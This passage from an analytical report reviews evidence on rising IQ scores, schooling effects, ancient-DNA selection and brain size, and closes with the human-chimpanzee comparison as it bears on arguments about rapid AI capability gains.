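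The results for single subtests need caution. When the researchers modeled each subtest separately, Picture Completion showed no gain between cohorts, while Similarities gained about 3.6 IQ points per decade. This is hard to reconcile with the combined model's result that Picture Completion rose faster than g and Similarities rose more slowly. The separate models fitted the data very well, but the combined model reached only about 0.62 on a standard index of fit, for which researchers usually want a value above 0.95. Giangrande and colleagues attribute this partly to using a single factor, which cannot represent the verbal and performance groups that Wechsler subtests also form.

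They also assumed measurement invariance without testing it. The archive lacks the answers to individual questions, so they could not check whether any of them had become easier or harder. The sample was 89 percent White, in a city where the White share fell from 82 to 69 percent over the period.

Even so, the study makes it hard to attribute the gains to flaws in one research design. Children born later did better on the same version of the test, and revisions of the test lowered scores by roughly as much as that improvement would predict. Giangrande and colleagues cite nine earlier studies that also found uneven gains, out of proportion to g, and two that found the opposite, including the small study of Austrian pilots and air traffic controllers. The size of the gain in g is less certain because the estimate depends on the assumption that most subtests kept their intercepts.

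### Weaker correlations in Austria

Other researchers have looked at the positive manifold, the tendency of people who score well on one cognitive test to score well on others. If people now develop some abilities much further than others, the correlations between tests should weaken.

Andrzejewski and colleagues compared the scores of 1,392 Austrian residents aged 14 to 85, whom a test publisher had recruited in 2005, 2011 and 2018 to set norms for a test of number series, arithmetic word problems, mental rotation, long-term memory, verbal comprehension and verbal analogies. Scores on all six parts rose between 2005 and 2018, by 0.66 to 0.91 standard deviations. The share of variance that a single factor explained fell from 90.8 percent to 90.1 and then to 89.2. The average gap between a person's verbal and numerical scores widened from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.67.

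The changes are small, and the fall in shared variance was not statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence tentative, but they also cite a later comparison of the same test's original sample with one recruited in 2024, which found a significant weakening.

The gains look too large. A rise of 0.91 standard deviations in thirteen years is more than 10 IQ points per decade, over three times the usual rate, and Andrzejewski and colleagues warn against taking some of their rates at face value. A likely reason is that the samples differed in education. In 2011, 32 percent of the people tested had at least the qualification needed to enter university, compared with 58 percent in 2018. Austria's population cannot have changed that much in seven years. The test passed the invariance check between those two years, but this shows only that the questions worked the same way for both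 samples, not that the samples were alike.

Weaker correlations between tests, even if well established, would not show that g had stood still. Giangrande and colleagues warn against this inference, which several earlier studies had made. The strength of a correlation depends on the tests' loadings and on how much scores vary for other reasons. If the loadings of two tests fall from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, their correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.21 whether average ability has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Correlations can therefore provide some evidence about how abilities are related, but separate evidence is needed to determine whether people became more able.

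### A decline that passed the check

Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found measurement invariance together with falling scores in Germany. Their paper, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, used results from 19,474 students, most of them fifteen, who took part in the German rounds of PISA, an international survey of school performance. The students had 14 minutes for 16 puzzles. Each puzzle showed a sequence of three geometric figures, and the student had to work out the rule and choose the next two.

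Scores fell by 5.17 IQ points per decade. Measurement invariance held across 2012, 2018 and 2022 even at its strictest level, and estimated latent ability fell by 4.68 points per decade. Oberleiter and colleagues conclude that the students' ability declined, and that changes in the test or its format did not cause the drop in scores.

That conclusion may be too strong. Students took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers in later years, and about three quarters of the decline in latent ability came between 2012 and 2018. If working on a screen made all the puzzles harder to a similar degree, the difference would have appeared in the model as lower ability. So would a drop in effort, which is possible because PISA has no consequences for the students who take it. Between 2018 and 2022, the format stayed the same and estimated ability fell by about 1.4 IQ points, but schools had closed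 during the pandemic.

The Austrian and German results also disagree. Between 2011 and 2018, Austrian scores on number series rose by the equivalent of about 9 IQ points after the adjustment for invariance. German scores on figure series fell by nearly 4 points between 2012 and 2018. Both tests require finding a rule in unfamiliar material, and both passed the check. The German results deserve more weight because the samples are much larger and more representative, but they cover only one type of puzzle, and skill at it could fall while the rest of fluid intelligence stayed the same.

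### Hollow gains or specialization

The psychologist Arthur Jensen called gains "hollow" if they do not reflect a rise in g. On this reading, people have become better at particular tests, as students do when teachers drill them on past exam papers, but their general ability has hardly changed.

Specialization is another possible explanation for the same unevenness. Modern schools and jobs reward people for developing certain abilities highly, so those abilities grow more than others. Andrzejewski and colleagues compare this with a decathlete who starts training mainly for the high jump. The total score rises as long as the gains in jumping exceed the losses in the neglected events. Later the jumping improves more slowly and the total may fall, although the person is no worse an athlete. The same pattern across whole generations would explain why scores first rose and then leveled off or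 declined. Specialization does not explain the German result well, however. Oberleiter and colleagues point out that specialization alone should not lower performance in a specific skill. They suggest that figure puzzles may have become less important in everyday life, perhaps because children now spend less time on maps, puzzles and drawing.

Giangrande and colleagues reject the word "hollow" for two reasons. They argue that g is a statistical summary and should not be equated with intelligence. In one rival theory, mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child develops, which produces positive correlations without a single underlying ability. An uneven gain could then be a real gain in intelligence. They also note that iodine deficiency, prenatal alcohol exposure and brain injury lower some scores more than others, in a pattern that does not follow g exactly, and nobody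 calls those losses hollow.

The comparison with injury shows that a change can matter without following g, but not that the Flynn gains matter in the same way. The harm from a brain injury is visible in work and daily life, but scores on the Vineland scale showed no matching improvement in everyday competence as IQ scores rose. Determining how much the gains matter would require evidence from outside the tests.

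To show that people only scored higher, researchers would have to find that the later generation does no better on a broad set of questions that work the same way for both generations. Wicherts and colleagues did not find this, since only some subtests showed bias. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* suggests a way to look for it, by building new tests that separate the abilities that differ between generations from those that differ mainly within one. Supporters of this view would also have to show that the gains do not carry over to other demanding tasks.

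Supporting the specialization reading would require correlations that weaken significantly in several countries, in representative samples and on invariant tests. It would also require evidence of a link to what people do, such as a finding that those who train longest in one field develop the most uneven scores. Andrzejewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this directly. Specialization alone would not explain the Austrian results, because scores rose on all six parts of the test, so something must also have raised the general level.

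Both readings could be partly right. The Louisville results fit a moderate rise in general performance, with larger gains in some skills than in others, better than they fit a pure rise in g or no rise.

Neither reading implies that the structure of people's abilities changed much. Wicherts and colleagues give good reason to think that some scores from different generations do not measure the same ability. But intercepts can shift without changing how abilities relate to one another, as would happen if everyone became equally familiar with one type of puzzle. Weakening correlations between tests would be more direct evidence of a new structure, but in Austria the single factor's share of the variance fell by only 1.6 percentage points, which could be chance. People who do well on one mental test still tend to do well on the others.

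## What schooling does to thinking

Schooling expanded greatly during the century in which test scores rose, so it is an obvious possible cause. People with more education have higher IQs on average, but children with high scores tend to stay at school longer, which alone would produce a correlation even if lessons didn't raise intelligence. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) followed 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area and found that their test scores at age 11 correlated at 0.42 with their total years of education. Almost all the differences in schooling arose after that age, so they can't have caused the differences in those earlier scores.

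Schooling and intelligence probably each affect the other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with schooling and with intelligence to estimate the effect in each direction, and found effects of similar size. The method assumes that the variants linked to schooling affect intelligence only through schooling, which is hard to verify. Stronger evidence comes from cases where people got different amounts of schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability.

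### Reforms and birthdays

Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change in different years between 1955 and 1972. How long a boy stayed at school therefore depended partly on where and when he was born. In *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), Brinch and Galloway used military test scores, taken at about age 19, for 107,223 men born from 1950 to 1958. They compared the change in scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same period in those that had not. This comparison cancels out lasting differences between municipalities and any nationwide trend, including the Flynn effect.

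The reform added an average of only 0.163 years of schooling, since many boys already stayed on voluntarily, and it raised average IQ by 0.603 points. If it affected scores only by lengthening schooling, the effect of one extra year is

0.603 ÷ 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

A plain regression of IQ on schooling for the same men gives 5.1 points, which suggests that selection explains some of the simple correlation but not all of it. Brinch and Galloway also tested imaginary reforms two years before and two years after the real one, and found no significant effect.

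The estimate of 3.7 points has a standard error of 0.9, so anything from about 2 to 5.5 points is plausible. It drops to 2.4 if the analysis includes the last cohort before the reform, some of whom already attended the new schools. The reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum, so part of the gain may have come from different lessons rather than more of them. The estimate describes boys who would otherwise have left school early, and they may have had more to gain than those already planning to stay.

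School-entry rules provide another natural experiment. PsyPost's *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* gives the example of a district where children must turn five by September 1 to start kindergarten. A child born on August 31 starts a year earlier than one born on September 2, although they are almost the same age. Researchers plot scores against age within each grade and look for a jump at the cutoff, which they attribute to the extra year at school. In 1989 Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen applied this method to more than 12,000 Israeli children and found that a year of schooling raised scores about twice as much as a year of age.

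Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 data sets with over 600,000 participants. They included reforms, entry cutoffs and a weaker design, in which researchers compare people who had the same score in childhood but went on to different amounts of education:

| Design | Effect of one extra year (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Same childhood score, different schooling | 1.2 |
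| Reforms of compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| School-entry cutoffs | 5.2 |

The cutoff studies tested children aged about ten, often on material they had just learned. They estimated a gain of 6.2 points on tests of school subjects and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no cutoff study that followed the children into adulthood, so some of that gain may be a head start that classmates later make up. The effect of reforms, by contrast, was about as large in people around 70 as in 18-year-olds. Corrections for publication bias lowered the three estimates modestly, to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points.

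Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) challenged the smallest estimate in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, because childhood tests measure ability with error. Suppose two boys both score 100 at age ten, but one has a true IQ of 105 and was tired that day. He is more likely to go to university, and he will probably score higher as an adult whether or not he learns anything there. Researchers who compare people with equal childhood scores will therefore attribute his existing advantage to education. Eriksson and colleagues reanalyzed a British cohort from Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's data, correcting for this error and for an adult numeracy test that did not distinguish well between high scorers. The estimated effect of a year of higher education fell from about 1 point to 0.4. Their criticism does not apply to the estimates based on the reforms,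 which do not rely on childhood scores.

Other recent studies support an effect of schooling, but their results could also reflect selection. In *Assigned vs. observed relative age* (2026), third graders who had started school early outscored the oldest second graders on every cognitive measure. But parents and schools tend to choose able children for early entry, so this is weaker evidence than a jump in scores at a cutoff that everyone obeyed. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* describes a 2025 paper that attributed IQ differences between identical twins raised apart partly to differences in their education. One twin may have stayed at school longer because of an early difference in ability, even though the two have the same genes.

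### Which abilities improve

*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, 2015) separated the effect of schooling from that of age by using the dates of Swedish military tests. Almost all young Swedish men once had to take these tests at about 18, and the date was effectively random among those with the same birth date, home parish and expected year of graduation. A man tested in May had spent more days at school than a classmate tested in March, while one tested in August was older than one tested in June but had hardly any more schooling.

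Ten extra days of school raised scores on two crystallized tests, of synonyms and technical comprehension, by about one percent of a standard deviation. Days outside school had almost no effect on these scores. Extra school days made no difference to scores on two fluid tests, of spatial ability and logic. An earlier version of the paper, by Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012), converted the crystallized gains to about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 IQ points, for a 180-day school year.

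Other studies have found gains in fluid ability too. In Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's pooled data, an extra year of schooling added by a reform raised fluid scores by 2.3 points, although they counted tests of memory and processing speed as fluid. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, found that schooling raised fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence and working memory in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. The children's age may explain why this result differs from the Swedish one. Carlsson and colleagues studied young men in their last year of academic high school, who had probably already learned most of what school could teach them about solving puzzles.

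Schooling could improve performance on unfamiliar problems in at least two ways. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, school mainly trains particular knowledge and skills, but these may include strategies that help with reasoning and memory tests. School may also exercise working memory and reasoning more than the jobs that early leavers take. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* (2025) used changes in school-leaving ages to study how well people found their way in a video game, a skill that few schools teach directly.

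Ritchie, Bates and Deary asked whether education raises test scores by raising general intelligence (g). Their participants had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at age 11, and took ten cognitive tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, all controlling for the score at 11. In the first, education raised g, which in turn raised scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading on g. The second added direct effects of education on particular tests. The third had only direct effects, and it fitted best.

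"Direct" effects can be broad. In the best model, education was linked to seven of the ten tests, including pattern puzzles and block designs. The strongest link was with remembering a short story. The three tests without a link all involved holding and rearranging items in working memory. So education seems to have helped with a wide range of tasks, but not in the proportions that a rise in g would produce.

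That model's advantage was also small, and the three were almost identical on measures of absolute fit. The participants took only one test at age 11, which limits how well any model can account for their earlier ability. More than half a century of work and aging also separated their schooling from the later tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question in their meta-analysis either, because nearly all the studies reported scores on particular tests rather than g.

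### How much of the century's rise schooling could explain

A rough calculation can put limits on schooling's share of the Flynn effect, using the United States as an example. According to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, most Americans at the beginning of the 20th century spent no more than seven years in school, while about half of adults now have some higher education. The typical American has therefore gained about five years of school and one of college. The table multiplies these by low, middle and high estimates from the studies above and compares the totals with the worldwide rise of about 29 points:

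| Estimate | Points per school year | Points per college year | Total for six years | Share of 29 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 | 0.4 | 7 | about a quarter |
| Middle | 2.1 | 1.2 | 12 | about two fifths |
| High | 3.7 | 1.2 | 20 | about two thirds |

For school, the low figure is the reform estimate after correction for publication bias, and the high figure is the Norwegian result. For higher education, the low figure is Eriksson and colleagues' estimate. The calculation leaves out the 5.2 points from entry cutoffs because nobody has shown that those gains last.

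The calculation also assumes that the gains from successive years add up. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this, and they expected later years to add less. If they are right, the totals are too high. On the other hand, the calculation treats a school year in 1900 as equal to a modern one, though American pupils then attended for only about 100 days a year on average, so counting years understates how much schooling grew. The American increase also may not be typical of the 31 countries behind the figure of 29 points.

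In Norway, scores rose by about 1.6 points among men born from 1950 to 1958, and Brinch and Galloway attributed over a third of that rise to the reform. Norwegian schooling was changing unusually fast in those years, so the share may have been lower in other periods.

Extra years of school probably don't explain the whole rise in scores. If they did, scores should have risen most among those who used to leave school earliest. But in a 2011 study described in Scientific American, Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz used 1.7 million test results from American students in fifth to seventh grade and found that the top 5 percent had improved in step with the Flynn effect. Scores also fell among Norwegian men born after 1975, although Norway had not shortened their schooling. Better nutrition and smaller families may account for some of the remaining rise, and the content of schooling and work may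 also have changed in ways that can't be measured by counting years of school.

### Flynn and the habit of abstraction

Flynn himself attributed the rise in scores to such changes in content. He argued that modern life had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and take hypothetical questions seriously, habits that most people in 1900 had little reason to acquire. In his account, industrialization brought mass education and many more technical and managerial jobs that required abstract principles. Education led to further innovation, which increased demand for the same habits. This would explain why American children's scores rose so much on Similarities and pattern puzzles and so little on arithmetic and vocabulary.

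Flynn drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted on expeditions to Uzbekistan and neighboring Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932. In Scientific American, Flynn wrongly placed them in rural Russia in the 1920s. During the expeditions, the Soviet government was forcing peasants onto collective farms and running literacy courses, so Luria could compare people who had never been to school with neighbors who had recently had some teaching.

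In one task, Luria showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which three belonged together. A schooled person usually removes the log, because the others are tools. A 39-year-old peasant who could not read insisted all four belonged together, because the saw and hatchet were no use without wood. When the interviewer said someone else had left out the log, the peasant guessed the man must have plenty of firewood. Most of the unschooled peasants grouped objects by how people use them together, while young people with only a year or two of schooling generally grouped them by category.

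Luria also posed syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. He told people that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what color the bears there are. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear. Another said he had not seen a white bear himself and could not say, though he might believe an old man who had. Luria concluded that schooling and collective work had changed how people reasoned, not just what they knew.

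His comparison could not separate schooling from literacy or from the other upheavals of those years. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated schooling from literacy by studying the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, invented in the 19th century, which people learn from relatives and friends and use mainly for letters and records. Some Vai were also literate in Arabic from studying the Quran, and others in English from attending school.

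Readers of the Vai script generally did no better than nonreaders on classification and logic, which suggests that literacy itself does not transform thought. They did do better on narrower tasks that resembled their use of the script, such as combining separately spoken syllables into a meaningful sentence. Those who had attended English-language schools did better on syllogisms and were especially good at explaining their answers. Schooling thus had broader effects than literacy alone, but one of the clearest was on the ability to talk about reasoning the way teachers expect.

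The interview may also have influenced Luria's results. Teachers constantly ask questions they already know the answers to, but outside school this is odd. A villager questioned by a visitor from Moscow during a campaign against private farming might well avoid claiming anything he had not seen. Luria tried to put people at ease by holding long conversations in familiar places, but his questions were still strange to them.

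Later researchers found that unschooled people could often do what Luria's tasks seemed to show they could not. Joseph Glick, who worked with Cole among the Kpelle, another Liberian people, described farmers who sorted objects by use, putting a knife with an orange because the knife cuts it. They said a wise man would do it this way. When the experimenter asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects by category. In a 2005 study in Brazil, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that adults with little or no schooling reasoned more accurately from unfamiliar premises when told that the premises described a distant planet.

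These results count against the idea that schooling expands what people are able to think. The Kpelle farmers already knew the categories but thought sorting by them was foolish, and Luria's peasant understood the word "tools" but did not think it settled the question. Schooling probably changed which kind of answer people thought appropriate and how readily they gave it. This habit can matter a great deal, since someone who refuses to reason from a premise will struggle with algebra or law, but a year or two of lessons seems to be enough to instill it.

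The speed of that change may also help answer an objection to Flynn. The Swedish conscripts' extra school days improved their vocabulary but not their logic, the opposite of the trend in American children's scores over the 20th century. But if children pick up the habit of abstraction in their first few years at school, an extra month at 18 would add nothing to it. Flynn's explanation would then depend more on the spread of basic schooling and abstract work than on later schooling. That would make it less convincing for recent decades in rich countries, where nearly everyone had already been to school.

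Schooling may also change thinking without changing anything a brain scan can detect. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) examined a 1972 reform that raised the school-leaving age in the UK from 15 to 16. Scans taken decades later showed no evidence that the extra year had affected any of the structural measures. Such scans cannot show changes in the connections between individual nerve cells, where learning is thought to leave most of its traces.

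## Biological change: ancient DNA, brains and the comparison with apes

Test scores rose too fast in the last century for genes to be the main cause, but human biology could have changed over longer periods. Skulls show how large people's brains were, and since the early 2010s geneticists have compared DNA from ancient skeletons with DNA from living people.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

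Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence test results, each by a tiny amount, so researchers combine them in a polygenic score. They compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of living people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the result. A person carries zero, one or two copies of each variant, and the score is

polygenic score = sum of (copies carried × estimated effect)

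Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, calculated such scores for 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, the oldest of whom lived about 18,000 years ago, and for 6,438 living people. Their main difficulty was migration. Farmers from southwest Asia and later herders from the steppe moved into Europe, and a variant could become common there just because the newcomers carried it. The researchers therefore measured the genetic similarity between every pair of people and fitted a model to each variant:

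log odds of the variant = constant + selection × date + effect of shared ancestry

The log odds of a variant with frequency p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers counted a trend as natural selection only if knowing when people lived improved the prediction beyond what their ancestry explained. The polygenic score for height seemed to have changed dramatically before this correction for ancestry, but the change was no longer significant after it.

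The genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. These are standard deviations of the genetic score among people today, not of IQ. Scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the increase came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend was close to zero. Hundreds of variants contributed, and the researchers had to remove at least 449 regions of the genome before any of the three trends stopped being significant.

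Ancestry can also distort the estimated effects of the genetic variants that go into a score. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes a simulation in which northern and southern Europeans differ in height for purely environmental reasons. A careless study would link height to any variant that is more common in the north, and its polygenic score would then make the difference look genetic. Akbari and colleagues checked for this by using effects estimated in East Asia, whose population history is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and effects estimated within families. The upward trend in the schooling score appeared in both checks, though the family-based evidence was weak because the samples were small. They ran these checks mainly on schooling, so the support for the intelligence score is less direct.

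Even if the genetic trend is real, it may not have been a trend in intelligence. Akbari and colleagues point out that nobody could have measured years of schooling or intelligence test results in the societies where most of this selection took place. Many of the variants that raise these scores today also lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect. The researchers also split the schooling score into cognitive and noncognitive parts and found no significant difference between the two trends.

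The paleoanthropologist John Hawks welcomed the evidence for rapid recent evolution but called the use of polygenic scores the study's most controversial part. Hawks explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that a variant in a score often has no effect of its own but tends to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. Those pairings differ between populations, including past ones, so a score that works for modern Europeans may work poorly for people of the Bronze Age.

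The result also applies to only one part of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports that most studies of this kind have been limited to Europe. Hawks describes a related study of about 1,800 genomes from eastern Eurasia that found a similar general pattern of recent selection. African evidence will be harder to get because DNA decays faster in warm climates.

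### From a genetic score to IQ points

Converting the genetic change into IQ points requires the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ. If it is 0.3, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the shift predicts

0.74 × 0.3 × 15 ≈ 3.3 IQ points in 10,000 years

The assumed value is near the top of the published range. Oxley, Wilding and von Stumm (2024), in *DNA and IQ*, pooled 32 estimates from nine samples and found a correlation of 0.245, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.184 to 0.307. That interval corresponds to 2.0 to 3.4 IQ points. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* reports scores that explained 3.6 to 6.8 percent of the variation on a reasoning test, equivalent to correlations of 0.19 to 0.26. Oxley and colleagues also cite a score built from data on schooling that explained 9.9 percent of the variation in intelligence,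 a correlation of about 0.31.

These correlations probably overstate how much the variants affect the people who carry them. Parents who pass on high scores may also provide a home that helps their children do well on tests. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that the link between a child's education score and school results at age 16 fell from 0.34 to 0.22 after adjustment for the parents' scores. If the same reduction of about a third applied to IQ, the estimate of 3.3 points would fall to about 2.2.

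The estimate could also be too low, because a polygenic score misses most of the relevant variants, which could have changed too. A study of Iceland shows how much difference this can make.

### The opposite trend in Iceland

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, examined 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average polygenic score for education was lower in later generations. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later. With each additional standard deviation in the score, women had their first child about seven months later and had 0.084 fewer children. The whole difference in women's number of children came from births at age 21 or younger.

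A simple comparison by year of birth exaggerates the decline. The researchers collected DNA between 1998 and 2014, by which time many of the oldest Icelanders had died, and people with high scores were more likely to have survived. In the full sample the score fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, but among people born from 1940 onward, few of whom had died, it fell by 0.012. Kong and colleagues took 0.010 as their estimate, which they calculated separately from how many children people had and when.

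In a smaller group with IQ results, each standard deviation of the score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the decline predicts a loss of only 0.038 points per decade. But the score explained just 3.74 percent of the variation in education. Kong and colleagues assumed that all the relevant genes together explain 30 percent, and that the genes missing from the score had changed in the same way as those in it. The predicted loss then becomes

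0.038 × (30 ÷ 3.74) ≈ 0.30 IQ points per decade

The same reasoning applies to the ancient DNA. A correlation of 0.3 means that the score explains 9 percent of the variation in IQ, while twin and family studies attribute about half of the variation to genes. If every relevant gene had changed in step with the score, the rise over 10,000 years would be 3.3 × (50 ÷ 9), or about 18 points. This is a bold extrapolation, because it assumes that a modern correlation held for 10,000 years and then multiplies the resulting estimate more than fivefold. Even so, the rise would be only about 0.02 points per decade, less than a hundredth of the rate of the Flynn effect.

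Iceland's genetic score for schooling fell by 0.010 standard deviations per decade, much faster than it rose in ancient times. At that rate, the decline would cancel the long-run gain of 0.63 standard deviations in about 630 years. Kong and colleagues said the trend might be temporary, because its direction and size depend on social conditions. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in Estonian men and women, and cites similar results from Norway, Finland and Sweden. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* found that several polygenic scores in Britain had shifted by about 5 percent of a standard deviation over 30 years, but emigration or differences in who volunteered for the study could have caused the shifts.

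The claim that human biology has hardly changed in the last five hundred years holds up reasonably well for the genes linked to test scores, at least in the region with the best data. Selection has continued, but its estimated effects are small compared with those of schools and other changes in the environment.

### Whether brains have shrunk

Akbari and colleagues also tested a polygenic score for brain volume and found no significant trend, but brain size may still have changed. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is only 0.26, so a rise of 0.63 in the schooling score implies an expected change of about 0.16 in the volume score. If the standard error was near 0.12, as it was for their other scores, the study would usually have missed a change that small.

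Skulls provide a more direct measure, but researchers disagree about them. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analyzed 985 skulls and fossils from the human lineage. They found that brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and again about 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once societies stored knowledge and made decisions collectively, and compared this with the evolution of brains in ants.

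In *Did the Transition to Complex Societies in the Holocene Drive a Reduction in Brain Size?* (2022), Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the data and found no such reduction. More than half the skulls came from about the last hundred years, and only 23, from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, came from the period when the decline supposedly began. Those 23 are too few and too scattered to date a worldwide change to within a few centuries. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why.

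Even with a clear answer, we could infer little about intelligence. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ among living people. A fall of one standard deviation, roughly a tenth of the brain's volume, would predict a loss of 3.6 IQ points. As with reaction times, though, this conversion may not hold between periods. Average brain size can also change with body size or nutrition.

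### What separates people from apes

None of these recent changes comes close to a change of kind. Writers who want a biological example of one usually go back to the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, about six million years ago. The two species are close relatives, but only humans have science, cities and spacecraft.

The human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's but seems to follow the same building plan. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the nuclei in small samples. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) reported that an average man's brain has about 86 billion neurons. She also found that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 11 times as heavy, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is about 35 times as heavy. With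 86 billion neurons, a rodent's brain would weigh about 35 kilograms and a primate's a little over a kilogram. The human brain is close to the primate figure, so she described it as a scaled-up primate brain.

This is evidence against the idea that people have an entirely new kind of brain, but not against changes in wiring, which cell counts cannot detect. The number of neurons alone does not determine ability. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. One study estimated that long-finned pilot whales have more neurons than people even in the cerebral cortex, though it used a different counting method.

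For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks tested how well they understood space, quantity and cause, and the social tasks tested how well they imitated, communicated and read other people's intentions. The children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68 percent of the time on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 percent of the time and the apes only about a third of the time. In one social task, an adult showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube. The children usually copied the method, while the apes tended to bite or smash the tube.

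The study suggests that children start with a special talent for learning from others, which gives them access to everything their society knows. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the comparison was unfair, because the children interacted with a member of their own species while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. The children were also only two and a half, far from adult ability, so their equal scores do not show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things.

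In 2010 Herrmann's group used the same tests to look for what this report calls a change of structure. They found a separate factor for spatial skills in both chimpanzees and children. One further factor covered the chimpanzees' remaining physical and social skills, but the children had a factor for each, which means that their physical and social skills varied more independently. The result needs repeating because the study had only about a hundred subjects of each species, but it is more direct evidence for a change of structure than anything in the record of IQ scores.

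Language is the best candidate for wider reach, and genetic evidence suggests that its biological basis is old. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026), Casten, Koomar and colleagues studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after our ancestors split from chimpanzees but before they split from Neanderthals about 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1 percent of the genome. In a group of 350 children, variants within them explained about 4 percent of the differences in core language ability, slightly more than the variants in all the rest of the genome. They had no significant link with nonverbal IQ. The group was small, but larger samples gave some support to the link with spoken language.

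Casten and colleagues then calculated scores for 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia. The general cognitive score rose over time, as Akbari and colleagues had found, while the score for the language-linked stretches stayed flat for nearly 20,000 years. In ten genomes from Neanderthals and their relatives the Denisovans, the language score was above average. These results fit an early and gradual origin of language, but they don't rule out Chomsky's proposal of a single decisive mutation, because a study of differences among living people would miss a mutation they all carry.

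### What the comparison implies for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used human evolution to argue that small improvements in a mind can have very large effects. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that evolution produced modern people from an apelike ancestor without needing more and more time or selection for each gain in ability. If evolution did not face sharply diminishing returns, engineers might not either, and a modest change to an AI system could make it far more capable than people.

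The biological step was modest, if tripling the size of the brain on an existing plan counts as modest. But it is hard to credit that step with the whole difference between people and chimpanzees today, because most of the visible gain came long after the brain had reached its present size. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived by hunting and gathering in small groups. Farming is about 12,000 years old and modern science only a few centuries old, yet Akbari and colleagues found almost no trend in the relevant genes over the last 2,000 years.

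The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), attributes most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. In his view, people differ mainly in their ability to learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate closely within groups. He argues that individual human brains are not better at everything because, he says, chimpanzees have better working memory. That example is weak because it rests largely on a young chimpanzee named Ayumu, who could remember the positions of numerals flashed briefly on a screen, and later experimenters found that people could match him after practice.

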